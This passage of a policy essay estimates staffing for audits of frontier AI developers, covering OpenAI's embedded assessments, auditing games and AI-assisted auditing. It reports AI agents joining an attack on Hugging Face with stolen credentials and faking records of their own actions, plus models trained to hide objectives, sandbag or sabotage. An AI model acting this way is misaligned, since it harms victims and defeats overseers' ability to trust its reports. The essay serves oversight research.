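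The paper's appendix has a second estimate, which is closer to a true workload method. Eleven specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits estimated how many people each part of an audit would take for one model. They estimated that in one to three years, if the risks proved high, each of four kinds of open-ended work would need 10 to 100 people working for a month. The four kinds were expert attacks on the model, attempts to draw out dangerous abilities or tendencies, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its wider social effects. Together they would take 40 to 400 person-months per model.

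If an auditor has nine productive months a year, auditing six developers with two major models each would take between 53 and 533 people for those four parts. This range is too wide because it adds up all the low ends and all the high ends, and the experts were unlikely to be wrong in the same direction every time. Even so, "hundreds" fairly describes the upper half of the range, and one mid-sized agency could employ the number of people in the lower half.

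### OpenAI's November agreements

By late 2026, there was a little actual practice to compare with the guesses. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI gives the clearest staffing figure. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Six people is nearly a third of the staff that McAleese listed for Apollo in 2025.

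METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It will be able to sample saved versions of the model and read OpenAI's monitoring records. METR may also assess the monitoring itself, but the scope of that assessment had still to be agreed. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will help monitor and debug training. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and thezvi thought it looked a lot like contract work.

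Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of how good OpenAI's own alignment evaluations are. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI will pay for computing but not for Transluce's work. OpenAI can vet the staff, ask for redactions and refuse further access, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. The two organisations plan about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027.

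Critics objected mostly to the limits on assessors' access. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back. thezvi added that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

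Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI can choose which staff the assessors may speak to, and that the company conceded in a footnote that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises access to source code, training data and monitoring systems where an evaluation requires it.

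The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and the lack of an industry standard doesn't excuse OpenAI from meeting the standard Altman set. The agreements are still an improvement on a few days with a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued in September that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo and METR will now see some of that earlier stage.

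### A worked estimate

Apollo's six people worked for four months, a total of 24 person-months. This figure can serve as a first activity standard for an in-depth assessment of one risk area at one developer. Apollo's four questions all concern subversion, so they count as one area. A fuller programme might cover four areas by adding biological weapons, cyberattacks and the security of the developer's own systems.

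Suppose that six developers each have all four areas assessed twice a year:

6 developers × 4 risk areas × 2 rounds × 24 person-months = 1,152 person-months

If each person works nine productive months a year, that requires 128 people. The nine months account for both the WHO's available time and its category allowance. Someone who loses seven weeks a year to leave, holidays and sickness has 45 left. If training and administration take 13% of those, about 39 weeks remain, or nine months.

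The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Input | Starting value | Lower need | People | Higher need | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | 4 | 85 | 10 | 213 |
| Risk areas | 4 | 3 | 96 | 6 | 192 |
| Rounds a year | 2 | 1 | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| Person-months per assessment | 24 | 12 | 64 | 36 | 192 |
| Productive months per person | 9 | 10 | 115 | 8 | 144 |

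The programme would need 14 people if every input took its lower value and 1,080 if every input took its higher value. Neither is likely, but a planner who presents 128 without the table hides how much that estimate depends on the inputs.

Legislators can set the number of rounds. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes the proposed Frontier Act in the US, under which larger developers would undergo an independent compliance audit every year and publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every quarter. One full round a year brings the estimate down to 64 people. If outsiders had to repeat the full round each quarter to check the company's assessments, the estimate would rise to 256. They could probably do less each quarter, since much of a developer's monitoring and paperwork will not have changed in three months.

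The person-months per assessment are the least certain input. The WHO's activity standard is the time a job takes when done properly, whereas Apollo's four months are the time it agreed with OpenAI for a pilot. That may be too short to answer the question, or it may include set-up work that nobody will have to repeat. If the same six people had six weeks, as Transluce did, each assessment would take about 8.3 person-months and the programme would need only 44 people. A developer that negotiated shorter visits would therefore lower the apparent need for auditors without making its models easier to audit.

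Using past practice as the standard can understate the work an audit needs, as the Hugging Face inquiry shows. Three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises, or 18 person-days. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A planner who used those 18 person-days as an activity standard would wrongly conclude that there are already enough auditors.

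The estimate of 128 people also depends on work arriving evenly and people being able to switch between jobs. If all six developers wanted their rounds at the same time, 24 teams of six, or 144 people, would have to work at once. Biologists cannot fill a gap in the security team, so each specialty needs some spare capacity. Incidents also add unscheduled work. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts for surges, which would be cheaper than employing enough people for the busiest month. Independent second opinions make experts easier for the public to trust, but they require doing some work twice. Repeating a quarter of the assessments with a second team would raise the total from 128 to 160.

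These figures look close to the 100 to 200 people who already do outside technical checks, but most of them have other work. The estimate also leaves out the people who develop new tests between audits, as well as managers and support staff. I would treat 128 as the size of a modest programme for six companies, and as the minimum for any country that wants thorough checks of all the main risks.

### If ordinary systems need audits too

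So far the estimate covers only frontier developers. Far more organisations use AI to screen job applicants, set insurance prices or triage patients, and some of those uses already require audits. New York City, for instance, requires yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools.

Experts surveyed by Stein's team in 2024 estimated that a governance audit of one advanced model took roughly one to four person-months. An ordinary system should usually be simpler to audit. The next table shows how many auditors are needed if each system takes two person-months, or half a person-month with a standard checklist and ready-made tests.

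| Systems audited each year | Half a person-month each | Two person-months each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56 | 222 |
| 10,000 | 556 | 2,222 |
| 100,000 | 5,556 | 22,222 |

The numbers of systems are illustrative, because the actual number depends on what a law counts as a separate system. With 1,000 systems at two person-months each, the combined total would rise from 128 to 350. With 100,000 systems, frontier auditors would be a negligible share of the total.

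The case for basing staffing on risk is strongest here. A regulator that inspected a random 5% of 10,000 systems, at two person-months each, would need 111 people instead of the 2,222 needed to inspect them all. Random selection would still give every company a reason to follow the rules, provided the penalties were large enough, and the regulator could also inspect the systems with the most complaints. Most of this work also resembles the work that governments leave to private auditors, because there are many firms and the tests can be standardised. A shortage of people who can audit a hospital's triage software is a different problem from a shortage of people who can tell whether a frontier model is scheming, and a single total for "AI auditors" would not show either shortage.

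### When more staff would not help

The workload method assumes that an extra auditor can do extra auditing. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) give reasons to check this assumption first. They simulated audits with small neural networks called probes, which they trained to judge another model from whatever information the auditor could get. They varied three resources: access, data and compute. Access ranged from the model's outputs alone to the activity of its hidden layers, the internal stages between input and output. Data meant the number of queries the auditor could make, and compute meant the size of the probe.

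In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, across 1,650 small models built for the purpose. More queries and a larger probe helped more than deeper access to the model. In the second task, a developer might secretly report the model's answer to an input other than the one the auditor sent. Access was decisive, and access to the early hidden layers helped most. The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. The first level of access to the hidden layers was crucial, while extra data and compute helped modestly. For kinds of lies that were not in the probe's training data, more compute helped, but deeper access did not always help.

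Goyal and colleagues conclude that the three resources can sometimes replace one another, so an auditor who is refused access to a model's internals might ask for more queries instead. Their results cannot be turned into a staffing formula, because they did not vary the number of human auditors and two of their three tasks used toy models. The results do suggest which audits a large outside workforce could do. A bias audit of a hiring tool may need little more than many queries and some computing power. An auditor who suspects that a developer is doctoring the model's answers needs to see inside the model, and adding more auditors without that access is unlikely to help.

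The Hugging Face investigators were in a similar position. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved in the breach. More people could, and probably should, have read more transcripts, but even a team of thirty could not have queried the model.

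## Whether a few exceptional auditors can replace many competent ones

The estimate of 128 people assumes that auditors within a specialty are interchangeable, which could be badly wrong. If the best auditor finds what ten ordinary ones miss, a government should look for a dozen remarkable people and pay them whatever they ask. But a dozen people, however clever, will leave most of the work undone if the main difficulty is its volume.

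### The case for a small elite

Research output is very unequal. In 1926 Alfred Lotka proposed that the number of authors who write n papers in a field is proportional to 1/n². *Bibliometric and network analysis of acute conus medullaris syndrome* gives the example of a field where 100 authors write one paper each, about 25 write two and 11 write three. *Biosensors* describes a later extension, the law of square roots, which says that half of a field's publications come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total number of authors. If that held for the 100 to 200 people who do outside technical checks of frontier AI, 10 to 14 of them would produce half of the results.

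Later tests support the inequality better than the exact laws. *Structural biases in digital health intervention and health equity research* covers 24,881 authors. About 6% of them, or roughly 1,500 people, contributed more than half of the publications, whereas the law of square roots predicts 158. *Trends in the Study of Motivation in Schizophrenia* covers 622 authors, of whom 467 wrote one article, 106 wrote two and 23 wrote three. Lotka's rule predicts 117 and 52 for the last two groups. The drop is even steeper in *From environmental awareness to ecological behavior*, where the most prolific of 2,485 authors wrote only eight papers. *Economic Entropy and the Cobb-Douglas Function* found that authors in one area of econophysics do not fit the law. Prolific authors are rare in all these fields, but in several they are less far ahead of their colleagues than Lotka expected.

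Paper counts are also a poor measure of talent. The schizophrenia articles had 5.5 authors on average, and a senior researcher with a big laboratory can share credit for many papers without contributing the main idea to any of them.

A better argument for relying on a few exceptional auditors is that once they publish a method, any auditor with enough access can use it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced a technique now called user persona sampling. The auditor makes a chat model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, and that message may reveal things the model was trained to hide when writing as the assistant.

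Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, improved the trick by having a second model supply many varied prompts. They tried it on some of their 56 test models, each deliberately given a hidden behaviour. One behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. An AI investigator rarely noticed this through ordinary conversation, but with the improved tool it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool worked because the model, when made to write as a user, invented users who worked at Anthropic.

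Researchers are still inventing methods like this. In November 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reported a method that worked on all seven models tested. The researchers chose the seven from 13 AuditBench models because they showed their hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. Success on those seven is little evidence that the method works on subtler cases, but it suggests that the set of auditing methods is far from complete. In a field this young, one more person who can invent methods could be worth more than fifty who run the existing tests well.

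No single invention is likely to be enough, though. The best tool in AuditBench raised the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 58%, with most of the gain on models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour. On the hardest models, which were trained on examples of the behaviour and then strongly trained not to confess it, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points. Even a large number of auditors may fail on such models if they have only older methods.

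### What each extra reviewer adds

The argument for using many auditors is that different people notice different faults. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) analysed 11 studies of how people find usability problems, which are features of a program that confuse its users. In some studies ordinary users tried the program, and in others evaluators inspected it. When 15 people tested an office software package, they ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person each.

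Suppose that each reviewer has the same chance p of finding any given fault. The chance of missing it is 1 − p. If n reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^n. Together they therefore find, on average:

share of faults found = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nielsen and Landauer's average value for p was 0.31. If p is 0.3, one reviewer finds 30% of the faults, two find 51% and five find 83%. Each new reviewer finds 30% of the remaining faults, so each adds less than the one before.

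The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many ordinary reviewers it takes to match an exceptional one. Three groups inspected the same automated telephone banking system. The average non-specialist found 22% of its problems, and the average usability specialist found 41%. People who were experts in both usability and that kind of interface found 60%. By the formula, two ordinary specialists would find 65% and four non-specialists would find 63%, so either group would find slightly more than one of these double specialists. Individual skill also seems to carry over from one job to the next. When the same evaluators took part in two studies, the numbers of problems they found correlated at 0.57.

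The more a missed fault costs, the more reviewers are worth paying, but the number grows slowly. In Nielsen and Landauer's examples, a company should use nine evaluators if finding a problem is worth $1,000 and 16 if it is worth $15,000. For a very large project, they valued each problem at $200,000, doubled the costs, and got 21. They also advised against trying to find every problem in an early design, because fixing problems often introduces new ones and it is better to keep some reviewers for the next version. AI developers often change their models' safeguards, so auditors have the same reason to spread their effort across versions.

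### Faults that nobody on the team can see

The formula assumes that reviewers work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. Nielsen and Landauer knew that both assumptions were simplifications. The second matters more for auditing. Auditors who trained in the same place and use the same tools may all miss the same faults.

Suppose no one on the team can see a fifth of the faults, but each reviewer still finds 30% of all faults on average. Each reviewer then has a 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375, chance of finding any given visible fault, and n reviewers together find 0.8 × (1 − 0.625^n) of all faults.

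| Reviewers | All faults visible | A fifth invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 83% | 72% |
| 10 | 97% | 79% |
| 20 | over 99% | just under 80% |

No number of reviewers can find more than 80% of the faults, and the team could not tell this from its own results. Nielsen and Landauer estimate the total number of faults from how much the reviewers' lists overlap. If a second reviewer mostly finds the same faults as the first, there are probably few left to find. If F₁ is the average number of faults that one reviewer finds and F₂ the average for two together, they estimate p, the average share that one reviewer finds, as 2 − F₂/F₁ and the total as F₁/p.

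Suppose a system has 100 faults, 20 of which no reviewer can find. If one reviewer finds 30 faults on average and two find 48.75, the estimate of p is 0.375 and the estimated total is 80. A team that had found 80 faults would wrongly conclude that it had found them all.

Mixing backgrounds raises the share of faults a team can find. If two groups of auditors were each blind to a different fifth of the faults, with the same individual ability as before, six people from one group would find 75% of the faults, while three from each would find 87%. Even if six people from one group each spotted 60% of the faults visible to them, they would find just under 80% of all faults, still fewer than the mixed team of ordinary auditors.

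This advantage depends on auditors noticing different problems, which their job titles do not guarantee. A biologist and a security engineer will probably miss different things, but two interpretability researchers who trained in the same laboratory may miss the same things, although a hiring manager could count them as two independent opinions.

A successful method can make this problem worse, because auditors who all adopt it share its gaps. AuditBench tested an AI investigator with and without summaries from Petri, a program that holds test conversations with a model and scores them. With the summaries, the investigator's success at recognising models that wrongly deferred to users rose from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But its success at recognising models that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37, partly because it relied on the summaries instead of exploring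 for itself.

Developers can also get a different view by letting another organisation run its own tests on their models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house misalignment tests on the other's public models, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Both are developers, so the exercise was no substitute for an outside audit, but it subjected each company's models to tests that the company had not written.

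### When a bigger team finds no more

Researchers have tested the effect of team size directly in software inspection, where programmers read a colleague's code to look for defects. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports a long experiment with professional developers building a commercial product. Each inspection had one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers, drawn at random from 17 experienced developers. When there were two teams, they either worked separately, or the second team waited until the code's author had repaired the defects found by the first.

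By the formula, four independent reviewers with a p of 0.3 should find 76% of the defects, against 30% for one. But *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997) reports that changing team size and the number and order of sessions made no significant difference to the rate at which inspectors found defects. Some combinations made inspections take much longer.

Perhaps the reviewers kept finding the same defects, or read less carefully because they knew others were reading too, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The experiment also left a lot of variation unexplained. The obvious candidates are the reviewers' skill and the code's difficulty, which would favour the case for a few exceptional auditors.

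The result is evidence against assigning four people to read a file that one could review, since the extra readers may not add coverage. It is weaker evidence against a large audit workforce, because most of its members would be examining different things. Four people who each test a different model cover more in the same time than one person can.

### What the auditing games found

In an auditing game, one group hides a fault in a model and another looks for it, so the organisers know the right answer. In the best-known example, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic scorers developers use in training, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

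Three of the four teams found it. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders (an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features), attacks through conversation, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, without access to its weights or training data. In a post on an open copy of this kind of model, Anthropic says the model withstands attacks by people who see only its outputs, so the fourth team may have failed because of its limited access rather than a lack of talent.

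The four teams' results show that such an audit is possible, but not how often one would succeed. Even if the teams were a random sample of auditors, three successes in four tries would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, and the game included no innocent models, so it couldn't measure how often auditors make false accusations. It also didn't compare large teams with small ones, or famous researchers with ordinary ones, so it didn't directly test whether a few exceptional people could replace many. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the participants now know the answer, so repeating the game with the same people would not help.

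A harder game went much worse for the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could detect models that hide their abilities during tests (sandbagging). Three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Some of the other three had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages. Another three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. They judged one of the five models correctly, strongly suspected all three that weren't sandbagging, and named one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy.

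The same team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer brought back much of its hidden ability, which showed the team that Cedar had been underperforming. The team ended with two of the five right.

In the first round, the team lacked a method it could trust. Its probes, which read a model's internal activity for signs of deception, would have led to somewhat better judgments than reading transcripts did, but they also raised false alarms, and the team gave them little weight. More people reading transcripts would probably have been fooled by the same distractions. In the second round, the team had a good method but too little time. It never ran the retraining test on the hacking tasks, where the other sandbagger, Oak, was hiding its ability, or on an innocent model called Yew. Taylor and colleagues later found that these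 tests would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew, so a few more competent people might have raised the score from two to four.

One person did far better in a game at Anthropic, although the test was easier. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does this kind of review in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the models and got all five right. The tester's own report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tester had flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but averaging hid their high scores. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

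This is the best single piece of evidence for the elite, but it has limits. The machine had already done the coverage, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. No ordinary auditor tried the same task, so there is no way to tell how much Bowman's experience mattered. He also missed some evidence. When researchers later tried persona sampling on one saboteur, it wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities. (AI agents can play such games without a human, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports one that found seven of ten implanted behaviours.)

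The choice of method mattered a great deal in the six rounds described in *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025). In each round, one team hid a bad behaviour in one of two similar models, and the other team had to identify the tampered model and work out what was wrong with it. In the first round, the tampered model labelled any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. A technique that slightly changes images to cause mistakes identified the tampered model 82% of the time, and every time after a hint. Another technique was right only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance, so having more people apply it would not have helped.

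Hints also helped in later rounds. One language model had learned to claim that incurable diseases could be cured. After a hint to ask it for stories about people with cancer, the auditors noticed that its stories tended to end happily, but they still did not work out the hidden behaviour. Outside a game, such hints would have to come from users or staff who notice something odd, so a large and varied group of observers has some value even if few of them could finish an audit.

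### Which work needs which people

Exceptional ability is most valuable where one person's work can serve everybody, mainly in inventing methods. It also matters when a single judgment decides the result of an audit, such as what to look for or whether to believe a probe that contradicts the transcripts. A team of average people can get both judgments wrong, as Taylor's did in the first round.

Coverage matters more once a good method exists and the fault could be anywhere. A brilliant auditor who skips Oak's hacking tasks will miss a fault there that a careful beginner would have found. Auditors have to run the test on every model and every important task, repeat it when the developer changes something, and read the suspicious transcripts, which takes competent people with enough hours.

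The programme in the worked estimate runs 48 assessments a year, each taking six people four months. If every team needs one exceptional person throughout, about 21 of the 128 auditors must be exceptional. If each assessment needs that person for only one month, to set the direction and weigh the findings, five or six would be enough, provided that employers can recognise them. In either case, the programme would still need more than 100 other auditors.

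People who invent faster audit methods can reduce the number of auditors needed. A method that halved the time for each assessment would halve that number, and exceptional skill at running the old tests is unlikely to do the same. The saving would be smaller if the new method revealed more things worth checking, as good methods often do.

If a government relied on five or six people to lead every audit, its audits would tend to miss whatever those people overlooked. It would be safer to choose them from different disciplines and employers, even if that meant passing over a slightly better candidate.

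## How far AI systems can replace human auditors

An AI system that could design the tests, run them and read the results would save more labour than any single new method. If such systems arrive within a few years, a government that starts training hundreds of auditors today may train more people than it needs. Wen, Qiu and colleagues make a similar case in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* about alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They argue that the number of human researchers limits progress, because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They also report that their AI agents outperformed people on one open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it.

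A developer can run hundreds of copies of an agent at once, each starting an audit with no knowledge of the last one, which it could not achieve by recruiting people. Anthropic also values fresh copies for testing audit methods, because they can replay an auditing game as often as researchers like. If the optimists are right, the way of working that requires the 128 people in the worked estimate will soon disappear.

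### Which tasks machines already do

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, divide audit tasks into three kinds: automated tasks, which AI does alone; augmented tasks, in which AI proposes and a person decides; and reserved tasks, which stay with people. They developed these categories for audits of online shopping assistants, in 15 sessions with industry practitioners. Similar labels apply roughly as follows to an audit of a frontier developer in late 2026.

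| Task | Status | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the claim and agreeing the scope | Human | Negotiate with the developer |
| Getting access | Human | Ask for records and notice what is missing |
| Designing tests | Assisted | Choose what to measure and check that the test measures it |
| Running tests | Mostly automated | Repair failed runs |
| Reading transcripts | Assisted | Read what the AI flags and sample the rest |
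| Judging the evidence | Mostly human | Decide what a finding means and how sure to be |
| Writing the report | Assisted | Correct the draft |
| Answering for the verdict | Human | Sign it |

AI assistance can help human auditors a lot. Park's team had 71 people attack a shopping assistant, with and without AI help. The AI suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted the reports. On average, 4.0% of attacks succeeded without AI help and 14.2% with it. But the AI's suggestions sometimes narrowed what the auditors tried next. The auditors also often accepted its assessments and drafts with little change, and an auditor who doesn't question a draft leaves the judgment to the AI.

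Studies of other kinds of audit also find that AI agents can do some of the work but still need human judgement. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) describes a trial of AI agents on Germany's IT-Grundschutz security standard. The agents were good at extracting a list of an organisation's systems from its documents, but inventing or forgetting one dependency between systems could invalidate the rest of the assessment. The paper recommends using AI as an "intelligent pre-processor" and advises against letting it make the final decision. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) examines whether an agent can find website designs that manipulate or obstruct users. The agent could work through the pages where people request their personal data and flag suspicious designs, but borderline cases still needed a human reviewer.

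Accounting provides the most precise figures. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 frontier models on 45 tasks that a junior auditor might do, such as tracing recorded sales to invoices. Each model tried every task eight times. The best model passed 69.17% of its attempts, but it passed all eight on only 20 of the 45 tasks (44.44%). If its failures had been spread randomly, it would have passed all eight on only about two tasks. Its failures were instead concentrated in the other 25 tasks, where it passed a little less than half of its attempts. A supervisor who knew which tasks those were could save a lot of effort by reviewing only them, but couldn't identify them from a single finished spreadsheet. Each task was also graded on only about ten checks, so work that passed could still contain errors.

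### Finding faults and fixing them

Auditing a model is less standardised than tracing invoices. In 2025 Anthropic built three AI agents to do it. The first investigates a model with an unknown fault, and Anthropic tested it on the game that Marks and colleagues had set for human teams, in which the aim was to find a model's hidden objective. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early idea. When many copies worked in parallel and software combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

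The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its test correctly distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The third holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but produced a large number of suspicious transcripts for a person to review. Anthropic also cautions that it developed and tested the investigator on the same game, that implanted faults may not resemble real ones, and that the agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person would not.

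These agents ran on older models, so their success rates probably understate what a current agent could do. Success rates can also overstate an agent's usefulness. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues let their investigator agent submit ten guesses about a model's hidden behaviour and counted the run as a success if any of them was right. A human auditor who received that list would still have to work out which guess to believe. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could surface the right evidence without helping the agent, which might ignore the tool, miss the useful results, or fail to turn them into an explanation.

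The saboteur game at Anthropic suggests that combining evidence can be harder for AI than reading it. The automated tester flagged the right transcripts, but its overall report missed two of the three saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues note that the tester would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones. Better summaries might also reduce the need for a human reader.

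*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) makes the boldest comparison between agents and experts, though it concerns repairing models, which is a different job from auditing them. The study covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false) and revealing private information, with three to five benchmarks for each. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and sent the result to a separate program for scoring.

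The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. Chen's team took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. They also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

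For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

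Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly. The agents could learn from every attempt, whereas the humans could not test or revise the ideas they submitted. The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is partly due to luck. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better than these 28. Chen's team concluded that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

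That advice leaves auditors with the harder task of deciding what to measure. The agents had a score to improve because people had already identified the failure, found ways to measure it, and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. An auditor often has to find a failure that nobody has identified yet. The study is good evidence that agents can search quickly when a reliable score exists, but much weaker evidence that they can decide what should be scored.

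### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best test so far of how much reading an outside team can delegate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work, which was done by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because they had pointed out that their data was incomplete. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the unauthorised message board.

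Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. If they averaged one million tokens each, a conservative assumption, each would contain about 750,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one transcript and 65,000 hours to read all 1,300, or about 42 years at 1,560 working hours a year. Nobody would read every line, but three people could not have read even a tenth of the text in six days.

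So they gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents, often directing teams of other agents, sorted messages, searched for patterns, picked out passages for the humans to inspect, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR took no payment. At $150 an hour, the rate researchers received in Chen's study, that amount would have bought about 2,700 hours, or 1.7 years of one person's work.

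The AI readers helped METR establish that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents faked parts of the record of their own actions. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They also tried to trace each of 100 random messages from the board to the agent that sent it. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

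METR reported that one AI reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to catch such errors and expected that others remained. The search for faked records also missed some that were made by the agent that had started the message board.

The AI readers also tended to see events from the attackers' side. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader that wrote up the incident did not make the deception clear. A second AI reader then suggested that the first might have made the incident sound too serious, because the other attacking agents had approved the change.

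METR could not rule out deliberate deception either. GPT-5.6 Sol had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack, so METR was asking a model to report on what its own copies had done. The investigators noticed no lies, but they weren't confident that they would have caught any. They believed a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they considered a similar investigation without AI "completely infeasible" in the time available.

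Greenblatt himself called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told reporters that the field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time". TNW also pointed out that the company under investigation had supplied both the tool and the credits. The criticism is fair, but it mostly concerns how little time six days allowed. The Decoder reports that METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. AI let three people attempt a job that would otherwise have needed dozens, but they could not vouch for all of the result.

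### Checking the AI auditor

An AI auditor may share the faults of the model it audits. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises this concern about AI systems that do safety research. Models with the same weights, data or training may make the same mistakes, and these may not resemble human mistakes. Training also tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice, which leaves the ones people are least likely to catch. Many correct-looking results could then lead to a confident but wrong safety assessment.

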